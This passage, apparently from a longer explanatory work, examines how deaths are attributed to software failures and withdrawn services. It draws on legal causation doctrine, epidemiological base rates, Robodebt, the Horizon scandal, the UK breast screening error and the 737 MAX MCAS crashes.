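English judges have disagreed about whether a rise in risk can prove what caused one person's death. *Sienkiewicz v Greif* concerned a woman who died of an asbestos cancer. In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Smith said that a claimant could prove causation by showing that the exposure at least doubled the risk. She probably meant "more than doubled", as Laleng and Feeny (2022) point out in *Law and Epidemiological Evidence*, since exactly doubling the risk gives only even odds that the exposure was the cause. In the Supreme Court, Lord Rodger told other courts not to follow her. The employer had raised the woman's risk by only 18 per cent, but her family still won because English law has an exception for this cancer that requires proof only that the employer materially increased the risk.

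If the groups are comparable and the claimant is typical of them, the doubling rule is a mathematically cautious way to prove causation. But it is a mistake to reject a claim just because the relative risk is below 2. A relative risk of 1.5 means that PN is at least 33 per cent, so it could be 60 per cent. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court case about smoking, also says that a relative risk below 2 does not by itself settle whether causation is more likely than not. Yet in *Mather v Ministry of Defence* (2021), the ministry argued that a claim must fail as a matter of law unless the exposure had more than doubled the claimant's risk of multiple sclerosis.

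Laleng and Feeny also imagine a case in which a low relative risk helps the injured person. A woman gets a blood clot after a long flight, and her insurer refuses to pay because the policy excludes clots caused by long flights. One review put the relative risk at 1.7, which gives a lower bound of 41 per cent for the probability that the flight caused the clot. If the insurer has to prove that the exclusion applies, that number alone is not enough. An insurer that excluded deaths caused by software outages would have the same difficulty.

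The New York blackout of 2003 shows how unevenly the rule would work after a disaster. The 122 per cent rise in deaths from accidents gives a lower bound of 55 per cent, and the 25 per cent rise in deaths from disease gives 20 per cent. A court relying on these estimates would compensate the families of accident victims but not the families of people who died of disease, although disease probably accounted for most of the 90 excess deaths. The accident figure is also uncertain, with a statistical interval that puts the lower bound anywhere from 22 to 74 per cent.

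### Deaths that an excess leaves out

PN, as calculated here, concerns whether a patient would have been alive on day 30. The law usually requires less than this to establish cause. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005), courts also treat an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise have happened later. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) showed that excess deaths can miss a great many of these hastened deaths.

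The main example is a group of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test, 24 of whom develop leukaemia over 20 years, when only 18 cases would be expected. The radiation may have caused mutations in six men and had no effect on the others, in which case it caused six cases. But it may instead have brought every case forward by five years. Without it, six of the cases would have appeared after the study ended and the other 18 later within it, so the radiation played a part in all 24. Both accounts fit the same totals, and a larger study would not help to choose between them. That would require knowing how radiation causes leukaemia.

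The hospital outage can also be read both ways. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 patients would normally die each day, or 300 in 30 days. If the outage brought every death forward by ten days, everyone due to die in the next 40 days would die within 30. That is 400 deaths, so the excess is still 100, but the outage hastened all 400.

Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) answers this objection by saying that researchers can calculate relative risks within particular periods after the exposure. That helps when a hazard has a clear time pattern. In the hospital example, however, researchers would find 110 deaths on the first day and then the usual 10 a day. The relative risk from the second day on would be 1, even though the outage hastened all of those later deaths.

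Greenland and Robins describe a starker case, in which an exposure halves everyone's remaining life. If the unexposed death rate is constant, the rate among the exposed is exactly double. A claimant who needed a relative risk above 2 would lose, even though the exposure hastened every death in the group.

A uniform ten-day shift is an extreme assumption, since most hospital patients are not about to die. But it means that the death rates can't establish more than "at least 100" without medical knowledge. Greenland and Robins suggest estimating the average length of life lost instead, which requires a good comparison group but no theory of how the exposure kills. An average still wouldn't show whether the widow's husband had lost days or decades.

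### Certain deaths, unprovable cases

If the two death rates are right, the outage certainly killed at least 100 people. But each of the 400 families can show only a 25 per cent chance that the outage killed their relative, so a court that relied on the doubling rule would dismiss all 400 claims. Under that rule, a company could cause such outages for years without paying damages for any of the deaths.

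A higher risk reverses the error, as it did for the coroner judging ten late ambulances. If 700 people had died instead of 400, PN would be at least 57 per cent and all 700 families could win, including about 300 whose relatives would have died anyway. Families can avoid having their cases decided by the overall death rate only if they have evidence about the individual patient, such as a log showing that a scan was late.

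One legal remedy is to treat the lost chance of survival as an injury in itself. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), the Supreme Court of Washington State let a claim go ahead even though a late cancer diagnosis had only cut the patient's chance of surviving five years from 39 to 25 per cent. The highest court in Massachusetts accepted the same idea in 2008 and said the award should be calculated by subtracting the later chance from the earlier one and multiplying the difference by the full damages.

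English courts have refused to award damages for a lost chance of recovery in medical negligence cases. In *Hotson* (1987), a hospital failed to diagnose a boy's hip injury for several days, and the trial judge awarded him a quarter of full damages because prompt treatment would have given him a 25 per cent chance of avoiding permanent damage. The House of Lords overturned the award. It reasoned that his outcome was already settled when he reached hospital, because the fall had probably destroyed too many blood vessels for treatment to work. On this view, the 25 per cent reflected the doctors' uncertainty rather than a chance the boy had lost. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where a delay had cut a cancer patient's chances from 42 to 25 per cent, the Lords refused again by three votes to two, partly because of what such claims might cost the health service and insurers.

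Paying families for the lost chance of survival would also award too little. The outage lowered each patient's chance of survival from 97 to 96 per cent. If full damages for a death are $1 million, one percentage point is worth $10,000, and the families of the 400 patients who died would receive $4 million. But the outage killed at least 100 people, and full damages for 100 deaths would be $100 million. Payments would reach that total only if all 10,000 patients were awarded $10,000 each, including the 9,600 who survived, and courts are unlikely to pay survivors for a reduced chance of survival.

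*Liability in proportion to risk* avoids this by multiplying the damages by the probability of causation. Greenland and Robins discuss a version that Senator Orrin Hatch proposed for radiation cancers in 1984. Under this approach, each of the 400 families would get $250,000, a quarter of the full $1 million. The company would pay $100 million in total, which is the right amount if the outage killed 100 people and hastened none of the other deaths. But the 100 families who lost someone because of the outage would get only a quarter of what they are owed, and the other 300 would be compensated for deaths it did not cause.

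Greenland and Robins object that nobody knows what fraction to use. If the radiation hastened all 24 leukaemias, every soldier deserves full compensation, but if it caused six, each deserves a quarter. The data fit both possibilities. They add that when two companies' products combine to cause a disease, the fractions can total more than 1, so a victim could collect more than the whole loss.

Compensation schemes have adopted proportional payment more readily than courts have. *Statistics in Toxic Tort Causation*, an older law article, reported that judges had not adopted scholars' proposals for it. The House of Lords adopted it for asbestos cancers in *Barker v Corus* (2006), holding each negligent employer liable only for its share of the risk. That left victims to bear the shares of bankrupt employers, and Parliament reversed the ruling for mesothelioma within three months. A British compensation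 scheme for nuclear workers with cancer makes partial payments when the probability of causation is as low as 20 per cent. *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports that South Korea has calculated such probabilities for compensation cases since 2005. These schemes work because scientists have studied radiation for decades and can agree on a table of risks, which nobody has for software.

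### Dividing the deaths among causes

Even when a death certainly would not have happened without the outage, it may have had other necessary causes. Suppose 30 people die because of a bug, a missing backup and a slow response, and fixing any one of these would have saved all 30. Each caused 30 deaths, so adding up the deaths from each cause gives 90, although only 30 people died.

Nothing has gone wrong in that sum except the temptation to read it as a death toll. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give an example with invented cancer rates per 100,000 people a year:

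| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

Among people who both smoke and drink, smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75 per cent, because only 3 would occur without it. Drinking accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67 per cent. The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent because some cases would not occur without both smoking and drinking, so they are counted under each.

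The percentages of deaths due to different causes can add up to more than 100, because one death can have several causes. Rothman and Greenland say that scientists have got this wrong in public arguments. When a paper in the 1970s blamed workplace exposures for as much as 40 per cent of cancer, some critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet and alcohol and objected that too little was left over. Likewise, if understaffing accounts for 80 per cent of the deaths in an ambulance backlog, a faulty AI dispatcher could also account for 80 per cent of them.

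Sometimes people do need shares that add up, as when three companies have to split a bill. The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, provides them. Imagine adding the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and credit each cause with the deaths that appear when it arrives. Its share is the average over all the orders. The bug, the missing backup and the slow response can arrive in six orders. No deaths appear until all three are present, so whichever comes last gets all 30, and each comes last in two of the six:

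(2/6) × 30 = 10

Each cause gets 10 deaths, and the shares add up to 30. The shares need not be equal. In the cancer example, smoking adds 3 cases if it comes first and 9 if it comes second, an average of 6. Drinking adds 2 cases if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, an average of 5. These averages and the one case that would have occurred anyway add up to 12 cases.

A hospital deciding whether to fix the bug should use the figure of 30, because that is how many people the repair would have saved. Using 10 would understate the repair's benefit by two-thirds. The figure of 10 suits a settlement between the companies, or a table of causes that must add up to the total number of deaths. The figure of 90 is not a death toll, but dividing it by 30 shows that each death had three necessary causes on the list. The degree of responsibility, a separate measure, is 1 for each cause because each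 was decisive.

A Shapley division depends heavily on how the causes are listed. If the software company's bug is split into two causes, a coding error and a failure to test, and all four causes were necessary, each gets 7.5 deaths. The company's total rises from 10 to 15, although the facts haven't changed.

The method also requires an estimate of the deaths under every combination of causes, most of which never happened. Three causes have 8 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi object to that burden in *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, and add that earlier Shapley proposals don't explain how to measure each component's contribution to a failure. They propose replacing faulty parts in a model of the system with parts that meet their specifications, and checking whether the failure goes away. Their approach is for systems such as automatic emergency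 brakes, whose speedometer, radar and control unit may come from different suppliers. It works best when each part has a written specification, which AI components often lack.

Qi and colleagues also warn that when people and AI systems work together, Shapley values may assign more blame to whoever contributes more to the task. An AI dispatcher could get most of the blame for a bad night mainly because it handled nearly every call.

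## How are deaths traced to a service that software withdrew or denied?

On 2 May 2018 Jeremy Hunt, then the British health secretary, told Parliament that since 2009 a computer failure had kept an estimated 450,000 women in England from getting their final invitation to breast screening. The failure might have shortened the lives of between 135 and 270 of them, according to the text of the statement on the website of Richard Drax, a Conservative MP. The range came from a statistical model rather than a list of women, and Hunt warned that the true number might be considerably lower.

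Deaths caused by withdrawing or denying a service are harder to trace than deaths in an outage. The Optus failure left records of failed calls that the company and the police could follow up. Nobody notices a missing screening invitation on the day it should have arrived, and any death that results comes years later, from a tumour that might have been fatal anyway. People who lose a service have also often relied on it because they are old, ill or poor, so their death rate is higher than the general population's even without the loss. An investigator who ignores this difference will blame the software for deaths that would have happened without it.

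### From missed invitations to shortened lives

England should have been inviting about 350,000 women in the oldest group each year, and for nine years it fell short by about 50,000 a year. That is where the 450,000 came from, according to Hawkes, in *Breast cancer screening error*, a news analysis for the medical journal The BMJ. The Cambridge statistician David Spiegelhalter then worked out roughly how many deaths this implied. The screening programme reckons that it prevents one early death for every 1,400 screens, and about 70 per cent of invited women turn up:

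lives shortened = missed invitations × attendance × deaths prevented per screen

450,000 × 0.7 × 1/1,400 = 225

A second calculation also gives Hunt's range of 135 to 270 deaths. According to the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018), a panel led by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot concluded in 2012 that inviting women to screening for 20 years prevents one breast cancer death for every 235 women invited, or 4.3 per 1,000. Spread over seven invitations, that is about 0.6 per 1,000 for each, the figure in the University of Oxford's analysis plan for AgeX, a trial of screening at younger and older ages. Multiplying 0.6 per 1,000 by 450,000 women gives 270 deaths, and assuming half the benefit gives 135. This calculation needs no separate allowance for attendance because the trials behind it compared invited women with uninvited women, whether or not those invited attended. Public Health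 England, the agency that advised Hunt, may have calculated the range differently.

Dividing by seven is the weak step, because it assumes that the last invitation does as much good as any other. Paul Pharoah, a Cambridge cancer epidemiologist, told Hawkes that there was no evidence about the effect of a single screen at the end of 20 years of screening. That last screen could do more good than average, since mammograms find cancer about three times as often in women aged 71 to 73 as in women aged 47 to 49. But some of the tumours found in older women would never have caused them harm, and Hawkes reports that missing the screen may have spared as many as 800 women unnecessary biopsies and operations. A minister quoted in Hansard (2018), Parliament's official record, admitted some surprise that clinicians disagreed about the benefits of screening women aged 70 and over.

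Fifteen doctors and academics went further in a letter to The Times, arguing that screening has no effect on deaths from all causes because treatment kills as many women as early detection saves. If they are right, the missed invitations caused no net deaths, although particular women could still have died because they weren't screened.

AgeX should help to settle this, because it offers some women, but not others, one extra screen after the usual last one. The University of Oxford expects to publish the first mortality results in 2027 or 2028.

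### What the reviews changed

| Date of estimate | Women affected | Lives shortened | Per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 450,000 | 135 to 270 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| June 2018 | up to 174,000 | fewer than 75 | under about 0.4 |
| December 2018 | about 122,000 | 0 to 34 | 0 to 0.3 |

The June figures are from Hunt (2018), who by then had better data than the first count, which had included women who had moved away or died. The December range is from Brine (2018), *Independent Breast Screening Review*, a ministerial statement issued with the review of the same name. The fall in the number of women alone would have cut the upper estimate from 270 to about 73. Brine did not show the calculation for the rest of the drop to 34.

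The review also found that the computers had broadly worked as designed. They selected women by calendar year of birth, so a woman's last invitation came in the year she turned 68, 69 or 70. In November 2013 officials wrote a new specification promising screening until a woman's 71st birthday, apparently without realising that the software worked differently. Public Health England's *Internal PHE investigation into the national breast screening incident of 2018* (2018) adds that a rule written for the AgeX trial later blocked attempts to invite the women affected by this mismatch. The rule was ordinary code and did not involve AI.

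The death toll therefore depends on which standard is used to decide who missed a screen. About 122,000 women missed one under the 2013 specification, but nearly all of them had already had their last screen under the programme's long-standing practice. The review observed that on this second reading "there was no incident". It also found around 5,000 women who had not received an invitation they were due even under the old practice, mostly because staff had made errors with two awkward computer systems. At 0.6 deaths per 1,000 invitations, that group would account for three deaths.

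The UK government's *Government response to the Independent Breast Screening Review recommendations* (2019) moved the start of the incident from 2009 to April 2014, when the specification was due to take effect. The government also promised that doctors would review individual cases and meet affected women who had developed cancer, or their next of kin, to discuss whether the missed screen could have mattered. Few such reviews could reach a firm answer from the statistics alone. The Marmot panel estimated that the whole programme reduces breast cancer deaths by 20 per cent. So even for a woman who died of the disease after 20 years without an invitation, the lower bound on the probability of necessity (the chance that she would not have died of it had she been invited) is 20 per cent. For one missed invitation it would normally be lower.

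### Robodebt and base rates

Hunt's June figures imply that about 44,000 of the 174,000 women had since died, of all causes. A report of "44,000 deaths after screening failure" would have been true, but it would have overstated the harm by a factor of several hundred. Something similar happened in Australia.

Robodebt was an automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, which ran from a pilot in 2015 until the government closed it in 2020. It compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records, often by spreading a year's pay evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half would appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they had correctly reported no income. The method was unlawful, and it used simple arithmetic, not AI.

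The title of Nature Trail's *Centrelink’s Robodebt computer scam (2016-2018) intimidated 2030 vulnerable Australians to suicide* presents an official count of deaths as a count of suicides by vulnerable people. According to McCutchan's *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths*, a fact-check published by RMIT University in Melbourne, 2,030 people died between July 2016 and October 2018 after receiving a letter that asked them to explain a discrepancy in their income. The department had sent 925,000 of these letters. Of those who died, 663 were recorded as vulnerable, for instance because of homelessness or mental illness, and 812 had later received a debt notice.

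The *base rate* is how often something happens in a group anyway, and it is what the figure of 2,030 lacks. A rough one is easy to work out. If the letters went out steadily over the 28 months, the average recipient had 14 months in which to die and enter the count:

925,000 × 14/12 ≈ 1.08 million person-years

At the time, roughly 0.5 in every 1,000 Australians aged 15 to 34 died each year, and about 3 in every 1,000 aged 35 to 64. The recipients' ages are missing, so the table covers three possibilities.

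| Share of recipients under 35 | Expected deaths under 35 | Expected deaths at 35 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 180 | 2,160 | 2,340 |
| Half | 270 | 1,620 | 1,890 |
| Two-thirds | 360 | 1,080 | 1,440 |
| Reported deaths | 429 | 1,601 | 2,030 |

The reported total falls inside the expected range, so most of these people would probably have died in the same period without a letter. The scheme may still have caused some deaths, because the expected numbers are uncertain. They would be too high if some people received more than one letter, and too low if they didn't account for the higher death rates that people on benefits tend to have compared with others of the same age. Either error could amount to several hundred deaths, enough to hide a real effect or make it look as though there was one when there wasn't.

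The 429 deaths under the age of 35 exceed the expected number in every row, though Nature Trail is a weak source for that figure. The excess could be a sign of harm, or it could just reflect how ill and poor some young claimants already were. The right comparison is with people on the same payments who got no letter.

A count of suicides has to be compared with the base rate for suicide. Jane Pirkis, director of the Centre for Mental Health at the University of Melbourne, told McCutchan that Australia had about 6,500 suicides over the period and that Robodebt was unlikely to have caused a third of them. At the national rate, about 120 of the recipients would have taken their own lives without the scheme. If it had caused another 50 suicides, the rise would have stood out against chance variation of about 11, provided somebody had matched the letters to causes of death.

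Nobody appears to have traced such deaths. Services Australia does not record why its customers die, so its systems could not pick up a possible connection between a payment decision and a death. When a senator asked how often they had done so, the agency answered "Nil" (*Question on notice no. 4*, 2025).

A reliable estimate of the suicides linked to Robodebt seems possible, although the royal commission that investigated the scheme thought it hard to see how anyone could produce one. Australia keeps a national index of deaths with their causes, and researchers regularly link it to other government records. They could compare people who got early letters with similar people whose letters came months later, much as the ransomware researchers used hospitals that attackers hit later as a comparison group.

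The commission used individual evidence to link particular suicides to the scheme. It found that at least three known suicides resulted from the scheme, according to BBC's *Robodebt*, and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". Two mothers had testified about their sons, and a third death appeared to follow from a letter sent in 2017. Rachel Siewert, the senator who had first obtained the figure of 2,030, said in 2020 that at least five families blamed a debt notice for a relative's suicide. In law a suicide may count as an intervening act, but the commission was deciding what had happened, not who should pay. AAP's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* reported that the commission also found officials had reviewed some of the deaths individually but had never reviewed the scheme.

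### Ten deaths after a welfare bug

In a later Australian case, ten people died after software errors wrongly cut off their income support, according to Morton, in *Ten dead after welfare glitch ignored by government*. Officials discovered the first bug in April 2020 but did not repair it until October 2023, and the repair introduced another bug. People who lost their payments had to wait four weeks before they could apply again.

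The first bug penalised about 1,300 people. If all ten who died were among them, and the agency followed them for four years on average, a typical working-age death rate of 2 per 1,000 a year would give about ten deaths even without the bug. These assumptions are generous, and Morton's article does not make clear which bug affected the ten.

With so few deaths, though, investigators need not rely on the rate. A coroner could open ten files and find out whether each person died in the weeks without money, what they died of, and whether they had been skipping meals or medicine. Services Australia could not or would not tell Morton whether any of the deaths were suicides. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which was investigating the wider system, said it might refer matters to other authorities.

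A baseline death rate drawn from the general Australian population would be too low for the people affected. About a third of payment suspensions under the same system fell on people with a disability, and at least 26 per cent on First Nations people, according to The Guardian (2025). First Nations people make up about 4 per cent of the population and die younger than other Australians.

Long delays also inflate a count of people who "died after" an error. Services Australia owed refunds to about 44,000 people, and some 2,700 of them died before it noticed, according to SBS News' *Nearly 44,000 Australians are owed Centrelink refunds. Some died without knowing*. That is 6 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent for the Robodebt letters, but these rates can't be used to judge which error was more dangerous.

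### Suicides and the Post Office's Horizon system

A British public inquiry has examined suicides linked to Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu and used in post offices from about 2000. Horizon was ordinary software with bugs that made branch accounts look short of money. The Post Office demanded that the people who ran the branches repay the supposed losses, and it prosecuted hundreds of them for theft and false accounting. Many lost their businesses and homes.

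Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chaired the inquiry, reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of Horizon. He did not definitively find that Horizon had caused all 13 deaths, but considered it a real possibility. At least 59 other people had contemplated suicide.

Counting suicides would have been little help here, because about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation, and at Britain's usual rate of around one suicide per 10,000 people a year, a group of that size would have some 20 suicides in 20 years. But families and the Post Office had connected each of the 13 suicides with the false shortfalls. Such a case is persuasive because of its timeline, in which a person with no history of mental illness gets a demand for money they never took, tells relatives about it, and dies soon afterwards. This is still weaker evidence than a call log,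 since relatives can be mistaken about why someone died, and the list will leave out people who had nobody to speak for them.

Horizon reported false shortfalls, and people at the Post Office then decided to treat them as proof. If they had investigated the shortfalls before prosecuting, most of the later harm would not have happened.

### Fingerprint checks at ration shops in Jharkhand

Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in the Indian state of Jharkhand, died in September 2017. Her mother said she had starved. The family had gone for months without subsidised grain because their ration card was not linked to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity database. Officials said she had died of malaria. Campaigners and researchers later listed several dozen alleged starvation deaths across India in 2017 and 2018, and connected more than half of them with Aadhaar problems.

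Hunger and malaria can both contribute to the same death, because a badly undernourished child is more likely to die of an infection. If she would have survived the infection with enough to eat, the loss of the ration passes the but-for test, whatever cause the death certificate lists. Showing this takes a medical history and an account of what the household was eating, and officials and families often disagreed about both.

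The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied the same reform with a randomised trial in areas of Jharkhand with about 15 million beneficiaries. The government introduced biometric checks earlier in randomly chosen sub-districts. The checks alone did not reduce theft of grain. They made little difference to how much grain most households received, but households that had not registered an Aadhaar number beforehand lost about 10 per cent of their benefits on average.

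The trial is strong evidence that the checks excluded people entitled to food, but it did not measure deaths. An average loss of 10 per cent could mean slightly less rice for every household, or none at all for one household in ten, which would be far more dangerous. About 100,000 out of 15 million Indians would normally die in a year, so a few dozen extra deaths would not have shown up.

The trial also did not test exactly what happened to Santoshi's family, because it varied the check at the shop counter and they had lost their card altogether. The same economists looked at cards that the state had cancelled in ten districts and found that about nine in ten had belonged to real households, not the invented ones the purge was meant to remove. Fingerprint matching is a form of pattern recognition, which some definitions would count as AI, but cancelling a card because a database field is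 empty involves no pattern recognition.

### Modelled deaths from the American aid cuts

The largest death tolls attributed to withdrawing a service come from cuts to United States foreign aid. In early 2025 the government froze foreign aid and then cancelled 83 per cent of the programmes of USAID, its main aid agency. Cavalcanti, Rasella and colleagues projected in The Lancet in June 2025 that this would lead to about 14 million additional deaths by 2030 (uncertainty range 8.5 to 19.7 million), including about 4.5 million children under five.

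They began with the past. Across 133 countries and territories from 2001 to 2021, they compared death rates with the amount of USAID money each country received per person, adjusting for income, health spending and other differences. High funding went with a death rate about 15 per cent lower. If that difference is causal, removing the money raises deaths by

1/0.85 − 1 ≈ 18 per cent

in a country that had been receiving a lot of it. The team then simulated each country's deaths up to 2030, once with funding at its recent level and once with the cuts, and took the difference.

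The result depends on USAID's money alone having caused the 15 per cent effect. Countries that received a lot from USAID often received more from other donors too, and some had governments that were getting better at running clinics. Adjustment removes these influences only to the extent that the data record them. The projection also assumes that the cuts last and that nobody makes up the shortfall. Many of the countries don't register all their deaths, so even the historical death rates are partly modelled.

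Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, instead multiplied spending on HIV treatment, vaccines, malaria, tuberculosis and emergency relief by published estimates of the lives saved per dollar. They concluded that American aid had been saving about 3.3 million lives a year. The Lancet projection averages a little over 2 million deaths a year. The two methods have different weaknesses but both give totals in the low millions. Both totals are estimates of the expected effect of large cuts, not counts of people who have died.

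Elon Musk, who led the US government's cost-cutting effort, said in March 2025 that nobody had died because of the pause in aid. In May Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told Congress that no children were dying on his watch. The government had issued waivers for life-saving work, and a model that left out waivers that worked would overstate the harm. But aid groups reported that programmes with waivers often did not receive their money.

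One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim of zero deaths, and reporters soon found possible cases. Reuters described the death of Pe Kha Lau, a 71-year-old refugee from Myanmar who depended on oxygen at an American-funded hospital in a camp in Thailand. The hospital sent her home when the freeze closed it, and she died four days later. She was already seriously ill, so a coroner might ask how long she would otherwise have lived, but losing oxygen is about as direct a cause of death as any in this field. Her case doesn't support the figure of 14 million, which depends on the model.

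No public evidence shows that AI selected the aid programmes for cancellation. It is reasonable to suspect that it did, because ProPublica reported in June 2025 that Musk's team had used an AI tool to pick out contracts for possible cancellation at the Department of Veterans Affairs. But without evidence about the aid programmes, these deaths should not be counted as harms from AI. The case is useful because the same method of tracing deaths would apply if AI had chosen which programmes to cancel.

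### Deaths from switching a service off to be safe

Withdrawing a service for safety reasons can also cause deaths. Suppose that each year an AI dispatcher fails to save 100 callers whom human staff would have saved, but saves 150 who would have died with human staff. If a city switches it off after a scandal, 50 more people will die each year. Investigators can find the 100 deaths in the call logs, but the additional deaths after the shutdown will look like ordinary deaths from causes such as heart attacks.

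The classic evidence on such *substitution deaths* comes from the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government closed US airspace for a couple of days, but many people avoided flying for months, and some of them drove instead, which is much more dangerous per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the same months of the previous five years and estimated that 353 more people died than expected, or about 118 a month. He later estimated about 1,600 extra deaths for the first year. The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon adjusted for weather, road conditions and trends, and estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and perhaps 2,300 in all.

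A rough calculation helps to choose between them. Americans flew about 8 billion fewer domestic miles a month that autumn than they would normally have done. Even if every one of those miles had become a mile driven by someone alone in a car, the average American road death rate of about 1.5 per 100 million miles would give

8 billion × 1.5/100 million = 120 deaths a month

Gigerenzer's figure is right at this limit, and the higher estimate is well beyond it. Some travellers must have stayed at home and others must have shared cars, so replacing flights with driving probably explains fewer than 120 deaths a month. Any remaining excess must have another cause. In 2009, Jenny Su and colleagues suggested that stress had made people drive worse. They reported that fatal crashes had risen in the northeastern states, near the attacks, along with citations for driving under the influence of drink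 or drugs. Those deaths would still be consequences of the attacks, but they would have happened even if everybody had kept flying.

Japan's government and power companies shut down nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Electricity became more expensive, and people heated their homes less. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths from cold in Japan's largest cities by 2014, while officials have attributed one death to the accident's radiation. The researchers compared regions where prices rose by different amounts, so their estimate depends on the assumption that nothing else affecting winter deaths changed along with the price.

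## How do crash investigators weigh software against the people around it?

Investigators don't need a statistical model to find out who died in an aircraft or car crash. Explaining the crash is harder because several people and machines may have made errors, and investigators have to describe the software's part alongside those of the pilots, drivers, mechanics and managers.

### How a safety investigation works

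Crash investigation agencies work to prevent the next accident and leave blame and compensation to the courts. In the United States, the law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) accident reports out of civil suits for damages, according to its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's equivalent agency, the KNKT, carries a notice that it may mislead anyone who uses it for a purpose other than safety. Counting deaths caused by software is another purpose, so the findings need careful reading.

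An airliner carries one recorder for instrument readings and control movements and another for cockpit sound. Together they show what the software commanded and how the pilots responded, second by second. Investigators also examine wreckage, maintenance logs and training records, and use simulators to test what might have happened otherwise. Some evidence turns out to be false. An engineer who had replaced a sensor on an Indonesian airliner the day before it crashed gave the KNKT photographs of the work. The clock in one showed a time before the new sensor had reached the airport, and others showed a different aircraft.

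The NTSB names a *probable cause*, its main explanation for the crash, and lists *contributing factors* after it. The KNKT lists only contributing factors, in chronological order and without ranking them. It includes anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, a looser standard than the but-for test. For example, air traffic controllers gave the Indonesian crew eight heading changes after the pilots reported a flight control problem, and the KNKT lists the resulting distraction as part of a contributing factor. Fewer instructions would have improved the pilots' chances, but nobody can say that the people on board would have lived.

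### From one faulty sensor to a dive

The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. The software at the centre of both, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), followed a fixed rule that engineers had written and used no machine learning, so these deaths don't belong in a count of deaths from AI.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX handled differently from earlier 737s when its nose was high. MCAS could act when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If a sensor then indicated too steep an *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

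Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. The KNKT reconstructed what happened:

1. The replacement sensor, on the left side, read about 21 degrees higher than the one on the right. A repair company had most likely calibrated it wrongly.
2. As the nose lifted off the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, a warning that the aircraft was about to stall. The warning was false, but it continued for most of the flight. The two pilots' instruments also showed different speeds and altitudes.
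3. After the crew retracted the flaps for the second time, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times in just over five minutes. Each time, the crew used electric switches to bring it back up. Using the switches also reset MCAS, so it started again a few seconds later.
4. The captain asked the first officer to take over but did not explain how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer had been busy with a checklist for unreliable airspeed, and the cockpit recorder had picked up what sounded like pages turning.
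5. Over the next minute, the first officer used the switches for about 10 seconds in all, while the automatic system pushed the nose down for about 24. The pull needed on the control column rose above 100 pounds, when the regulations allowed at most 75. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

MCAS worked as designed, but it responded to a sensor that falsely showed the aircraft's nose was too high.

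### What another crew's survival proves

The night before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor, and everyone survived. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit pointed out that the aircraft was diving. The captain switched off the stabilizer's electric motor, and the crew adjusted the stabilizer with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

The earlier crew's recovery is unusually good evidence that a crew could recover from the fault, so the later crew's response passes the but-for test as a cause of the deaths. The faulty sensor and MCAS also pass, and the earlier captain's report may too. He recorded three warning messages in the log but left out the shaking column and the use of the cut-off switches, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew learned about them. The comparison between the crews is not quite fair, because the earlier crew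 had an extra pilot and its captain had discussed the aircraft's problems with the engineer before departure. Neither crew had been told about MCAS, which did not appear in their manuals or training.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond correctly and in time if MCAS activated by mistake. Boeing therefore classed the hazard as "major" rather than something worse, which allowed MCAS to depend on a single sensor. The KNKT notes that such analyses leave human error out of their probability calculations, even when they depend on the crew to deal with a failure.

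After the Lion Air crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, made the less optimistic assumption that one crew in 100 would fail to cope. On that basis, it estimated in December 2018 that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life if Boeing did not fix the software. A software repair could have prevented all of those crashes, even though each would have involved a pilot's mistake. Boeing's eventual repair makes MCAS compare both sensors and stay off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and on Flight 610 they differed by 21 degrees.

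### Why investigators disagreed about the second crash

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A sensor again gave a false reading, and MCAS again pushed the nose down. By then Boeing and the FAA had told airlines how to respond, and the crew did switch off the electric motor. But they had left the engines near take-off power, and the plane was flying so fast that the hand wheel was too hard to turn. They appear to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

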